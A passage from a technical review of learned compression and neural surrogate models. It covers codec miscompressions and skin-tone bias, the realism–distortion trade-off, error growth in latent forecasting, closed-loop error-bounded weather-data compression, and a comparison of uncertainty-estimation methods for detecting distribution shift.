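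All of these detectors need the original, so the receiver cannot use them. Hofer wrote in February 2026 that there is often no reliable way to infer a change in meaning from the reconstruction alone. A sender could also have a language model describe the picture before and after compression. When Hofer and Böhme tried this in 2024, ChatGPT's second description left out the cross that had disappeared from the church tower, but it described a changed watch the same way both times. Current models are much more capable, so this trial is weak evidence against the idea.

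### Ordinary photographs and gaps in the training data

All these miscompressions occurred on ordinary photographs. Hofer and Böhme did not measure whether miscompression is worse on unusual ones, so their dataset cannot show how much distribution shift contributes.

The best evidence for a link to training data comes from faces. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine learned codecs at bit rates as low as 0.01 bits per pixel. As the bit rate fell, faces that the test dataset labels as African became lighter, while the skin tones of other groups changed less. To measure this, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise features such as skin type and eye shape, then ran them on the reconstructions. They defined bias as the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups:

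Bias = max over groups a, b of [Acc(a) − Acc(b)].

PSNR did not reveal the problem. For a codec trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the four groups had nearly identical PSNR curves. This can happen because PSNR is based on squared error, which is the same whether a face comes out ten brightness levels too light or ten too dark. Only one of these errors makes the face more like the majority of the training data.

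Qiu and colleagues then trained codecs on a racially balanced set of faces. The bias shrank in some cases but not in others, so imbalance is only part of the explanation. Because the experiment changed the training data directly, it is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing codecs would be. Some of the measured gap came from the classifiers, whose error rates on blurred images differed with skin colour, but human annotators confirmed that the codecs had altered some faces.

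More realistic decoders were not always more biased. The diffusion codecs had a severe skin-type bias for African faces, while the GAN-based HiFiC did not. But Hofer and Böhme note that GAN-based decoders had the strongest eye-shape bias in the same study. A codec can therefore pass a test on one feature and still fail on another.

### The cost of perfect realism

Better training data cannot remove the need to guess. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that applies even to a decoder that knows exactly how likely each original is. The theorem assumes that the original X is continuous, that the compressed data Y does not determine X, and that the decoder sees only Y, so its reconstruction X̂ is independent of X once Y is known.

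Cohen and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy power. For an image of *d* values, the inherent uncertainty is

N(X|Y) = (1/2πe) e^(2h(X|Y)/d),

where the entropy h(X|Y) reflects how widely the originals that fit Y are spread. For a single value with a bell-shaped distribution, N is simply the variance.

They measure realism by the divergence between two distributions, the originals that fit Y and the reconstructions that the decoder produces from Y. Perfect realism means zero divergence, so the decoder must draw at random from the originals that fit. The error X̂ − X is then the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. By a standard result, the entropy power inequality, its entropy power is at least the sum of theirs:

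N(X̂ − X|Y) ≥ 2N(X|Y).

For bell-shaped distributions, the minimum is exactly twice the inherent uncertainty. If the originals that fit a file vary by 10 brightness levels (one standard deviation), returning their average gives a typical error of 10. A perfectly realistic decoder has a typical error of about 14. Its squared error is double, as in the example of the 6 and the 8, and its PSNR is 3 dB lower.

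A less realistic decoder pays less. If the divergence may be as large as P, the factor of 2 becomes

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1),

which falls from 2 at P = 0 towards 1 as P grows. This formula uses one particular divergence, the Rényi divergence of order ½, whereas the doubling at perfect realism holds for any divergence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is harsher for larger images. But η depends only on P/d, and holding the total divergence fixed is a stricter demand on an image with more pixels, so part of that effect comes from how they state the problem.

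Entropy power measures the spread of the errors, not their size, so it is easy to read too much into the theorem. A decoder that always turned a certain file into the same wrong digit would add no spread of its own and would reach the minimum uncertainty. However sharp the digit, that decoder would not be realistic in the theorem's sense, because its output wouldn't vary as the possible originals do. Cohen and colleagues do prove that the mean squared error per value can't be lower than the entropy power of the error, so perfect realism also raises the minimum distortion. In their experiments on enlarging images and filling in missing regions, no method combined low uncertainty with high realism scores, but they did not test codecs.

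Distribution shift adds a separate error. For a single value, let *m* and *s* be the mean and standard deviation of the originals that fit the file, and *m′* and *s′* those of the decoder's outputs. The expected squared error is

E(X̂ − X)² = s² + s′² + (m′ − m)².

The first term comes from information that compression discards, and the second from random guessing. The third is a systematic error, such as the lightened skin, and misleading training data can make it large. A receiver can estimate *s′* by running a diffusion decoder several times with different random noise, but this does not reveal the systematic error, since every run may make the same mistake. Hofer and Böhme varied the noise in CDC and still found miscompressions. Maps built by conformal prediction can mark doubtful areas of a restored image, but calibrating them requires images whose originals are available.

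## How errors build up in predictor networks

When a predictor network forecasts a latent from its own previous output, each error becomes part of the next input, so even a tiny error per step can ruin a long forecast. By contrast, a wrong digit in a compressed photograph affects only that photograph.

### Three errors in an open loop

Write *f* for the encoder, *g* for the decoder and *h* for the predictor. Starting from the latent z₀ = f(u₀) of a known state u₀, the predictor computes ẑ₁ = h(z₀), then ẑ₂ = h(ẑ₁), and so on. This is an open loop, because no measurement of the true state corrects the forecasts along the way. If zₙ = f(uₙ) is the latent of the true state after n steps, the error of the decoded forecast is

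g(ẑₙ) − uₙ = [g(zₙ) − uₙ] + [g(ẑₙ) − g(zₙ)].

The first bracket is the error from encoding and decoding, which would remain even with a perfect predictor. The second combines the predictor's one-step errors, which move ẑₙ away from zₙ, with any error the decoder makes because ẑₙ is unlike the latents it received in training. *mLaSDI* (2025) derives a bound from the same split between autoencoder and predictor, and notes that the bound may not be tight.

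Encoding and decoding can add more error than the predictor does. *Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (2026) forecasts how airborne particles collide and stick together. Over 2,000 held-out simulations, its encoding and decoding error was 4.9 times as large as the error contributed by its predictor.

Zhang and Jo (2026), in *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, found something similar for the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid with steep moving fronts. They trained on the early part of a simulation and forecast the rest. In two dimensions, the autoencoder's relative error was 0.043 on the early part and 0.115 on the later part, where the forecasts had an error of 0.114. Nearly all the forecast error therefore came from compression, whose error grew 2.7-fold as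 the flow moved away from the training data. In one dimension, the forecasts were slightly more accurate than reconstructions of the true states, which is possible because the two error brackets can partly cancel.

### Multiply by L, add e

Let aₙ be the distance between ẑₙ and zₙ. Suppose that the predictor's one-step error, starting from a true latent, is never more than *e*, and that one step never stretches the distance between two latents by more than a factor *L*. Adding and subtracting h(zₙ) gives

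ẑₙ₊₁ − zₙ₊₁ = [h(ẑₙ) − h(zₙ)] + [h(zₙ) − zₙ₊₁],

so aₙ₊₁ ≤ L aₙ + e. The first bracket is the old error after another step, and the second is the new error. Starting from a₀ = 0 and repeating this k times gives

aₖ ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = e (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply k × e when L = 1.

With *e* = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is about 2.1 for *L* = 1.05, 0.5 for *L* = 1 and 0.18 for *L* = 0.95. In the last case, earlier errors shrink at each step, so the bound never exceeds *e*/(1 − *L*) = 0.2. When *L* is above 1, a more accurate predictor delays the growth of the bound only a little. With *L* = 1.05, the bound passes 1 after 37 steps, and halving *e* postpones this only to 50 steps, whereas with *L* = 1 it would double the number of steps.

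The bound is pessimistic because it uses the worst stretching in any direction, anywhere the forecast might go. Zhang and Jo also measured stretching along the true path, by multiplying the matrices of the predictor's slopes at successive latents. For the two-dimensional Burgers equation, the largest growth of a small error over many steps was typically a factor of 1.01. For the Gray–Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals that form patterns, it was about 52.

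In the Gray–Scott system, training on forecasts of every length up to a maximum, instead of only the longest, cut the relative error from 0.34 to 0.16. The stretching factor fell only from about 52 to 42, but the average one-step error in the latent fell by more than a third, from 6.7 to 4.3. The average accumulated error was then 3.8, less than the one-step error, so errors from earlier steps must have partly cancelled new ones, which the bound does not account for.

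The case L = 1 describes a flow that repeats itself, such as regular vortex shedding behind a cylinder. The flow's own dynamics tend to correct errors in the size of the oscillation, but errors in its timing persist. In *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, timing accounted for 97–98% of the error variance, although the network fell behind by only a few thousandths of a cycle over the whole forecast. It reproduced the size of the oscillation to within 0.15%. The timing drift was not apparent from the network's one-step validation error, which was about 10⁻⁶.

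Because that timing error grew steadily, the researchers could estimate its rate from a short stretch of true data and shift the rest of the forecast to compensate. When they varied the inflow slowly, so that each cycle differed from the last, the correction still removed about half of the error. The method needs a regular oscillation, and their analysis failed at a Reynolds number of 1,000.

### Latents the decoder never saw

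A forecast latent can be wrong in two ways. It may be a valid latent for a different state, so the decoder returns a plausible field for the wrong situation. Or it may correspond to no real state, so the decoder has to extrapolate.

Ordinary training does little to prepare a decoder for the second case. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) studied a decoder trained only on latents at most one prediction step from real data. They used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, and measured the distance from each forecast latent to the latent of the true state. On their scale, 1 is the average distance between the latents of two unrelated states. The distance reached 0.39 after 3.9 time units and eventually levelled off near 1.

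They then added a term to the training loss. The model ran on its own output for up to 128 steps, the decoder decoded the latent at each step, and the new term penalised the difference between the decoded fields and the true ones. With this change, the error took 6.97 time units to pass a set threshold, up from 3.87, with no extra parameters.

Part of the gain came from less drift, and part from better decoding of latents that had drifted. At a distance of 0.3 from the correct latent, the decoded error was 0.38 with ordinary training and 0.28 with the new loss. Shah and Shrestha don't estimate how much each part contributed. Widening the latent from 16 to 48 numbers made the ordinary model's forecasts fail sooner, after 2.27 units instead of 3.00, but made forecasts fail later with the new loss. A wider latent gives a forecast more directions in which to leave the training data, although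 the predictor also grew with the latent.

Most of the error in these early failures must have come from the model rather than from chaos alone. In this system, small errors take about 23 time units on average to grow by a factor of 2.7, so they would grow by only about 18% over 3.87 units. A predictor that worked directly on the fields, with no latent, lasted 7.00 units, as long as the improved latent model. These results come from one equation with 64 grid points, and larger systems may behave differently.

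### How a shift raises both L and e

Training keeps *e* small on latents like those in the training set. In a new physical regime, the correct next state may follow a rule that the predictor never learned, so *e* rises. *L* can also rise because the real system may be less stable in the new regime, as when a steady wake starts to shed vortices. In addition, training constrains the predictor's slopes only where there is data, so elsewhere the predictor may amplify errors that the real system would damp.

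The two changes reinforce each other, because a larger error carries the forecast further from the training data, where both quantities may be larger again. Even without this feedback, a shift that doubles *e* from 0.01 to 0.02 and raises *L* from 0.95 to 1.05 increases the bound after 50 steps about 23-fold, from 0.18 to 4.2. A one-step test on the new data would show only that *e* had doubled.

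A shift can also make forecasting easier. A more viscous flow damps disturbances faster, and a predictor that captures this will have a lower *L*.

### A closed loop that stores its corrections

Unlike a forecaster, a compressor has access to the true next state when it makes the file. Alhumaidi and colleagues use this to correct each forecast. They store the first two states exactly. At each later step, the predictor forecasts the next state from the two previous reconstructed states, and the compressor stores a rounded version of the forecast's error. Adding this rounded error to the forecast gives the reconstructed state, which becomes an input to the next forecast. The decoder runs the same predictor on the same reconstructed states, so it gets the same forecasts and can apply the stored corrections.

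Write *t* for a true value, *p* for its forecast and *d* = t − p for the forecast's error, also called the residual. The user chooses a relative tolerance ε, and *r* is the range of the variable over the whole dataset. With bins of width Δ = εr, the compressor stores *q*, the integer nearest to d/Δ, and the reconstructed value is p′ = p + qΔ. Then

|t − p′| = |d − qΔ| = Δ |d/Δ − q| ≤ Δ/2 = εr/2,

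because rounding moves a number by at most one half. The forecast has dropped out of the limit.

Suppose temperatures span 100 K and ε is 0.01, so the bins are 1 K wide. A forecast that is 0.3 K too low gives q = 0, and one that is 7.3 K too low gives q = 7. Both leave an error of 0.3 K, but 7 is rarer and takes more bits. Once the residuals spread over several bins, each doubling of their spread adds about one bit per value, so a predictor whose residuals are spread ten times as widely needs about 3.3 more bits per value.

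The reported errors suggest that the software's bins were twice as wide as the formula's. Rounding errors spread evenly over a bin average a quarter of its width. At ε = 0.001, the mean error of near-surface temperature was 0.065 K with either forecaster, which implies bins 0.26 K wide. The formula gives a width of 0.13 K, which is ε times the Earth's temperature range of about 130 K. With the wider bins, the error limit would be εr, which still meets the user's tolerance.

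The correction also stops errors from compounding. Each forecast starts from states that are within the limit, so its largest error at any point is at most about *L* × εr/2 + *e*, however many steps came before. *L* appears once instead of being raised to a growing power. If a shift raises both *L* and *e*, the file gets larger but no less accurate. The receiver can also use the stored corrections to work out how wrong the predictor was at every step, to within half a bin.

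The guarantee holds only if the compressor and decoder compute identical forecasts. The standard software for GraphCast, one of the forecasters in the test, can give slightly different results each time it runs on a graphics processor, so Alhumaidi and colleagues ran it on ordinary processors. Decoding the last state also requires decoding every state before it.

### Two thousand steps of weather

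They tested two weather forecasters in this loop, GraphCast and the much larger Aurora. A third model, the CRA5 codec, reconstructed each state separately, and they used its reconstruction as the prediction. The baseline was SZ3.1, a conventional compressor that predicts each value by interpolating between its neighbours. All four used the same rounding and coding steps on nine variables from the ERA5 weather archive, at 1,997 six-hour intervals, or about 500 days.

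The average error at ε = 0.01 did not trend upward over the whole sequence, whereas Alhumaidi and colleagues report that these forecasters diverge after about ten days in an open loop. This confirms that the loop works, but we can learn little about the predictors from it, because the corrections would have held the error down even if the forecasts had been terrible. Worsening forecasts would instead make the files larger.

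| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ3.1 | 198.8 | 36.1 | 11.7 |
| CRA5 | 136.7 | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Aurora | 109.7 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| GraphCast | 60.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 |

*Compression ratio for the whole dataset, not counting the size of the models, from Alhumaidi and colleagues.*

SZ3.1 made the smallest files at every tolerance. Aurora's compression ratio at the loosest tolerance would fall to 55.9 if the model's weights, which the receiver also needs, were counted. At the measured speeds, Aurora would take about ten hours to decompress the 1.7 terabytes, compared with 20 minutes for SZ3.1, although the two ran on different hardware.

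Yet at the loosest tolerance, Aurora compressed geopotential, a smooth field related to the height of pressure surfaces, by a factor of about 8,540, which is 9.6 times SZ3.1's 888. Such gains barely affect the total size because smooth fields already take up little space when compressed with SZ3.1. Humidity is harder to compress, and SZ3.1 reduces it by a factor of 47.9 compared with Aurora's 34.0. For a gigabyte of each field, Aurora's output would be 1 megabyte smaller than SZ3.1's for geopotential but 8.5 megabytes larger for humidity.

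### Why accurate predictions can make larger files

File size depends on which points need a correction, and average accuracy predicts that poorly. Suppose the compressor leaves errors below 0.5 uncorrected. A predictor that is wrong by 0.4 everywhere needs no corrections. One that is wrong by 0.1 at 90% of points and by 2 at the rest has a lower average error, 0.29, but needs corrections at one point in ten, which takes at least 0.47 bits per value if the coder treats each value separately.

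CRA5 behaved like the second predictor on near-surface temperature. After correction, its mean error was lower than SZ3.1's (0.36 K against 0.43 K), but it needed corrections at more points (7.6% against 3.8%) and its compression ratio was lower (103.5 against 117.4).

The arrangement of the corrections matters too. SZ3.1's were scattered like isolated specks, while those of the learned models clustered along coastlines and weather systems. The coder first assigns each value a code based on its overall frequency, then looks for exact repeats along the rows of the grid. Alhumaidi and colleagues argue that this makes two-dimensional clusters largely useless to it, and propose a coder that looks in both directions. (Their introduction says the opposite, that the learned models' residuals lack spatial coherence, but their maps support the later account.)

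Their figures show that the coder already benefits from some clustering of the corrections. On near-surface temperature, GraphCast needed corrections at 5.4% of points, more than SZ3.1, yet reached a higher compression ratio of 145.9. Coding each value separately by its frequency could not have achieved that ratio, so the search for repeats must have found long uncorrected stretches between the clusters. A two-dimensional coder might therefore help the learned models further, but nobody has shown that it would let them overtake SZ3.1 on the whole dataset.

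### Whether the weather test involved a shift

Alhumaidi and colleagues do not give the dates of their 500 test days, which may have been part of the models' training data. GraphCast trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and Aurora's training data included ERA5 from 1979 to 2020 (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024). Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CRA5*, trained their codec on 1979 to 2021 and kept 2022 and 2023 for validation and testing. If the test period began in 2022 or later, it was probably new to all three models, but a period in 2019 and 2020 would have been new only to GraphCast.

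Even the 2022 cutoff is uncertain for CRA5, because the test used publicly released weights. A copy of the project's code page, *CRA5 dataset now is available at OneDrive*, describes a released model with 268 variables instead of the paper's 159, and does not give the years it was trained on.

Unseen years would still be a mild test, since they come from the same planet and the same reanalysis system. Han and colleagues found that CRA5 compressed data from 2023 by about the same factor as its training data. The experiment shows that a closed loop stays accurate over a long sequence, and the derivation shows that it would stay accurate under a shift. No one has measured how many extra bits a real shift would require. Simulations of a much warmer climate, or of another planet's atmosphere, would be a better test.

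### A predictor that returns a distribution

A network that forecasts states nobody has simulated cannot correct its errors in a closed loop, because it has no true states to compare its predictions with. It can still try to return a range of possible states instead of one. *UQ-SHRED* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task, reconstructing a whole field from the recent readings of a few sensors. It feeds random noise into the network along with the readings, so repeated runs give different fields, and the spread of these fields is the uncertainty estimate.

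A network trained on mean squared error would learn to ignore the noise. UQ-SHRED instead runs the network twice for each training example and minimises the energy score

½(‖ŷ₁ − y‖ + ‖ŷ₂ − y‖) − ½‖ŷ₁ − ŷ₂‖,

where *y* is the true field and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two outputs. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards variety. If the truth is −1 or +1 with equal chance, a network that always returns 0 has an average score of 1. A network that returns −1 or +1 at random is off by 1 on average, but its two outputs also differ by 1 on average, so it scores 0.5. In general, the average score is lowest when the outputs have the same distribution as the truth.

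That guarantee assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, and it covers only inputs from the training distribution. To test the effect of a shift in distribution, Gao and colleagues trained on one simulation of a rotating detonation engine, in which a combustion wave circles a ring-shaped chamber, and tested on others with different starting conditions. The table compares the test simulation closest to the training one with a more distant one.

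| | Closer simulation | Further simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pressure error | 0.156 | 0.194 |
| Typical temperature error | 0.307 | 0.398 |
| Average width of 95% intervals | 0.556 | 0.569 |
| True values inside 95% intervals | 95.9% | 91.5% |
| True values inside 50% intervals | 69.5% | 56.9% |

*UQ-SHRED on the detonation engine, from Gao and colleagues.*

The errors grew by 24% and 30%, but the intervals widened by only 2%, so their average width would have given almost no warning of the shift. The 95% intervals were still fairly reliable, partly because UQ-SHRED had made them wider than necessary on the closer simulation.

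That caution also affects the comparison with other methods. Averaged over several interval levels, the gap between stated and actual coverage on the further simulation was 4.0 percentage points for UQ-SHRED, the smallest of all the methods tested, and 18.1 for a network that predicts a mean and a variance. But the shift lowered the coverage of the 50% intervals by almost the same amount for both, 12.8 points for UQ-SHRED and 12.6 for the other network. The difference was that the other network had started close to 50%. UQ-SHRED's advantage was clearer for the 95% intervals, where its coverage fell by 5 points and the other network's by 15. Adjusting UQ-SHRED's intervals by conformal prediction narrowed the average gap on the closer simulation but widened it on the further one.

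UQ-SHRED receives new sensor readings at every step, so it never uses its own output as input. In an open loop, a network of this kind would have to feed its random samples into the next step, and their spread would grow according to the network's *L*, not the real system's. If a shift makes the real system less stable than the one the network learned, the samples can stay close together while all moving away from the truth.

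## Five ways to estimate a model's uncertainty, compared

UQ-SHRED learned the width of its intervals from familiar detonations, so they hardly widened on unfamiliar ones. Other methods try to estimate how poorly the training data determine the answer for a given input, which might reveal a distribution shift. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) tests five of them on an autoencoder for fluid flow.

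### Missing knowledge and noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of relevant training data, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however much data the model receives. Imagine all the sets of weights θ that fit the training data well. Each gives a prediction μ_θ(x) and a noise variance σ_θ²(x) for the same input x, and the total variance is

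Var(y | x) = Var_θ[μ_θ(x)] + E_θ[σ_θ²(x)].

The variance of the networks' predictions is the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their noise variances is the aleatoric uncertainty. If three networks predict 19, 20 and 21 degrees, each with a noise variance of 4, the epistemic variance is 0.67 and the total variance is 4.67.

Many originals can compress to the same file, and more training data cannot restore the detail that rounding removed. This ambiguity acts as noise to the decoder, so *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Video Compression with Ensembles* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as aleatoric. A decoder that has learned to associate a latent with the wrong originals makes a different kind of error, such as lightening dark skin. Epistemic uncertainty ought to reveal such errors.

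Repeating a deterministic simulation gives the same field, so its data contain no noise, but a network with a noise output will still learn a value for that output. According to NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation for a toolkit that builds physics models, the output then reflects the errors that the network's main prediction cannot remove. It may also rise on unfamiliar inputs, so a warning based on total variance can work well even if the epistemic part contributes nothing.

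### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained from different random starting weights. All of them process the same input, and their disagreement is the uncertainty:

f̄(x) = (1/M) Σ f_m(x), u(x) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(x) − f̄(x)‖².

The networks in an ensemble should agree where the data determine the answer, and their starting weights should have more influence elsewhere. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) cites evidence that ensembles handle distribution shift at least as well as alternative Bayesian networks. Durasov and colleagues cite a large survey that found ensembles the most reliable method of this kind, but they also require the most computation.

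An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, M sets of weights and M passes for every input. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Neural Representations for Visual Analysis of Vector Field Data* (2024), an ensemble of 30 took nearly 30 times as much storage and training time as one network with dropout. Smaller ensembles need less storage and computation but give rougher estimates. With six members, the estimated standard deviation of a single value is typically off by about 30%.

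Compression adds another difficulty because separately trained autoencoders encode the same data differently, so one network's decoder cannot read another's file. The sender has to send M files or train M decoders for a single encoder. With a single encoder, any information it loses is unavailable to all the decoders.

Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal an error that they all make. Suppose each output is the truth plus a common error *b* and an individual error e_m. The average f̄ also contains *b*, so subtracting f̄ from each output cancels it. A linear autoencoder is an extreme case because its best reconstruction is unique, so every member that reaches it gives the same output. The ensemble's variance then stays at zero even when a shift along a dropped axis greatly increases the error.

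Nonlinear networks usually reach different solutions, so such perfect agreement is unlikely. But an ensemble's members still share their data, architecture and objective. Training each member on a random resample of the data, as *OOD-RL-Bench* does, adds variety, but each member then learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the network many times on the same input, and takes the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. Training takes about as much computation as it does for one ordinary network, but each estimate requires many passes. NVIDIA recommends 20 to 30 per input, and the vector-field study used 100.

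To see what determines this variance, consider an output that adds up the activations a_i of the last layer, multiplied by weights w_i. Each unit is off with probability *p*, and the software scales up the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p) to preserve the average. The variance is then

u = p/(1 − p) × Σ w_i² a_i².

The estimated uncertainty depends on *p*, which the user usually chooses. Raising *p* from 0.001 to 0.1 multiplies the variance by 111. The variance also grows with the strength of the activations, whether or not the input is familiar, so an unusual input that activates the units only weakly will get a low uncertainty. This is a realistic concern because Zhou's classifiers tended to respond weakly to images unlike their training data.

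NVIDIA's toolkit can learn a suitable dropout rate for each layer, but the resulting spread still does not measure distance from the training data. Its documentation also warns that standard software turns dropout off after training, so a user who forgets to turn it back on gets an uncertainty of exactly zero everywhere, with no error message.

Ma and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for codecs because it needs several decoding passes and gives random outputs. A receiver could avoid randomness in the picture by decoding it with dropout off and turning dropout on only for the uncertainty map, but it would still need the extra passes.

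### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network with weights θ*. It treats the loss near θ* as a bowl. Where the bowl is steep, the data determine the weights precisely, and where it is shallow, quite different weights would fit almost as well. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the shape of the bowl. The method gives the weights a bell-shaped distribution with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. For a single output value, the resulting uncertainty is

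u(x) = J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ,

where J(x) lists how much the output changes when each weight changes.

This method requires no retraining, but H has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. For a million weights, H has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Researchers often keep only the diagonal of H or apply the method to a few weights in the last layer.

Both simplifications discard information about what the network has yet to learn. Even with the full matrix, the method describes only the region around one solution and ignores other solutions that fit the data equally well. For a linear last layer, J(x) is the list of activations a_i. With a diagonal H, the uncertainty becomes Σ a_i²/H_ii, so weak activations again produce a low score.

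*Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (Miani, Warburg and colleagues, 2022) first applied the approximation to an autoencoder already trained on handwritten digits. The estimated uncertainty rose away from the training data and was good at detecting unusual inputs. But it was poorly calibrated, and maps of the uncertainty across the output images had little meaningful structure. The researchers therefore developed a version that updates the weight distribution throughout training. To make this practical for large images, they used an approximation of H whose memory use grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square.

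### Evidential regression

An evidential network makes one pass and returns four numbers, *m*, λ, α and β, for each value it predicts. They define a distribution over the possible mean μ and noise variance σ² of that value:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β), μ ~ N(m, σ²/λ).

The prediction is *m*, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

noise = β/(α − 1), epistemic = β/(λ(α − 1)).

λ acts like a count of relevant observations, since averaging λ noisy measurements divides the noise variance by λ. With α = 3, β = 8 and λ = 4, the noise variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1. With λ = 100 instead, the epistemic variance would be 0.04.

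The method adds almost no running time, but it needs a new output layer and a new training objective. A common term in that objective, |y − m| × (2λ + α), penalises large errors more when the network outputs strong evidence. This term is applied only to training data, so λ for an unfamiliar input is extrapolated and may be high.

Miani and colleagues found a similar problem in a variational autoencoder, a type of network that can predict a variance for its own output. After training on digits, the network gave its smallest variances far from the data. Evidential regression also uses a network's outputs to estimate how far to trust that network, but this experiment didn't test it.

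### Gaussian processes on latents

A Gaussian process predicts a value from nearby training examples. A kernel defines how similar two latents are, and a common choice is

k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)).

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and s² is the variance when there are no data. If **k** lists the similarities between a new latent and the training latents, K contains the similarities among the training latents, and τ² is the noise variance, then the uncertainty is

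u(z) = s² − **k**ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹**k**.

With one noiseless training point and s² = 1, this becomes

u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

at distance *d*. For ℓ = 10, the variance is about 0.01 at a distance of 1, 0.63 at 10 and 1.00 at 30. It is also 1.00 at 300. A latent ten times as far away may have a much larger error, but the score barely changes. Raising ℓ to 100 delays this saturation but makes nearby differences harder to see, since the variance at a distance of 10 falls to 0.01.

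Once the user has fixed the kernel and the noise, the uncertainty u depends only on the positions of the latents, not on the training outputs. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it therefore misses harmful shifts that leave the latent unchanged and flags harmless shifts that move it.

NVIDIA warns that a bottleneck before the Gaussian process can remove the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs. Every compressor has such a bottleneck by design, so the warning applies especially to a receiver that has only the latent.

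An exact Gaussian process also scales badly. With 100,000 training latents, K has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Approximate versions replace the training set with a smaller set of reference points, 1,024 in the NVIDIA recipe, and can then process an input in one pass. In NVIDIA's example, a model trained on cars with sloping backs gave its highest uncertainty around the extended roof and tailgate of an estate car. This is the desired response to an unfamiliar shape, but the example doesn't compare the uncertainty with the error.

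### Five methods on one flow autoencoder

Ebert and colleagues worked with simulations that track individual molecules inside small boxes and treat the surrounding fluid as continuous. The molecular part takes a lot of computation, so they studied a network that could replace it. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field in a box of 24 × 24 × 24 cells to a latent of 256 numbers. A recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, then forecasts the next latent.

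The training boxes lay behind a cylinder, where vortices form. The researchers compared familiar data, held out from the same regions, with three kinds of shifted data. The mildest came from distant parts of the same flow, where the vortices decay and velocities change more gradually. Another was Couette flow, in which moving walls drag the fluid and velocity changes linearly between them. The most severe was random noise with values in a similar range.

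They made five runs per dataset, each with 1,000 time steps, and averaged the uncertainty over the velocity field to get a score. The ensemble had six members. They applied dropout to three layers at a rate of 0.001, and the Laplace approximation covered at most 30 parameters of the last layer.

| Method | Distant flow regions | Couette flow | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
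| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential regression | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

*ROC-AUC for the autoencoder alone, from Ebert and colleagues.*

The ensemble and the Gaussian process detected all three shifts almost perfectly. The ensemble reconstructed the data most accurately, but the Gaussian process and evidential regression were both faster. Evidential regression had the largest reconstruction error on familiar data, and it detected the shift to distant flow regions barely better than dropout did.

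The Laplace approximation nearly always gave Couette flow lower uncertainty than the reference data. The ROC-AUC is 0.004 in the paper's heatmap and about 0.04 in its text, but both values support this conclusion. Reversing the score would make it an excellent detector of Couette flow but a bad detector of random noise, for which the ROC-AUC was 0.683 before reversal. A user who does not know what shift to expect cannot know whether to reverse the score.

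Ebert and colleagues blame the method's local treatment of the weights and its heavily simplified Hessian. The formula for the last layer suggests a more specific possibility, that smooth, orderly flows activate that layer weakly and so get low uncertainty even when they are new. Testing this would require the activations, which the paper does not report.

They attribute dropout's poor results to its low rate, which they chose to protect accuracy. A low rate makes the uncertainties small, but ROC-AUC depends only on their order, and in the one-layer formula changing *p* multiplies every score by the same factor. The low rate could still hurt the results by making the estimates erratic. In a layer of 256 units, a rate of 0.001 would leave every unit on in 77% of passes, so the variance would depend on the few units dropped in the other passes.

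The paper also reports a version of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). This version rescales each uncertainty to a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with a yes-or-no target based on a threshold. On Couette flow, the Laplace approximation had the best Brier scores of the five methods at all three thresholds, even though it ranked nearly every case the wrong way round. These scores evidently do not measure whether a method recognises the shift, so evidential regression's good Brier scores are weak support for the paper's description of it as competitive.

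### Adding the predictor

After this test, Ebert and colleagues added the recurrent network to three of the methods. For the Gaussian process, they measured distances between latents after the forecast. For evidential regression, they combined the distributions from the autoencoder and the recurrent network.

| Method | Distant flow regions | Couette flow | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
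| Gaussian process | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential regression | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

*ROC-AUC for the autoencoder and predictor together, from Ebert and colleagues.*

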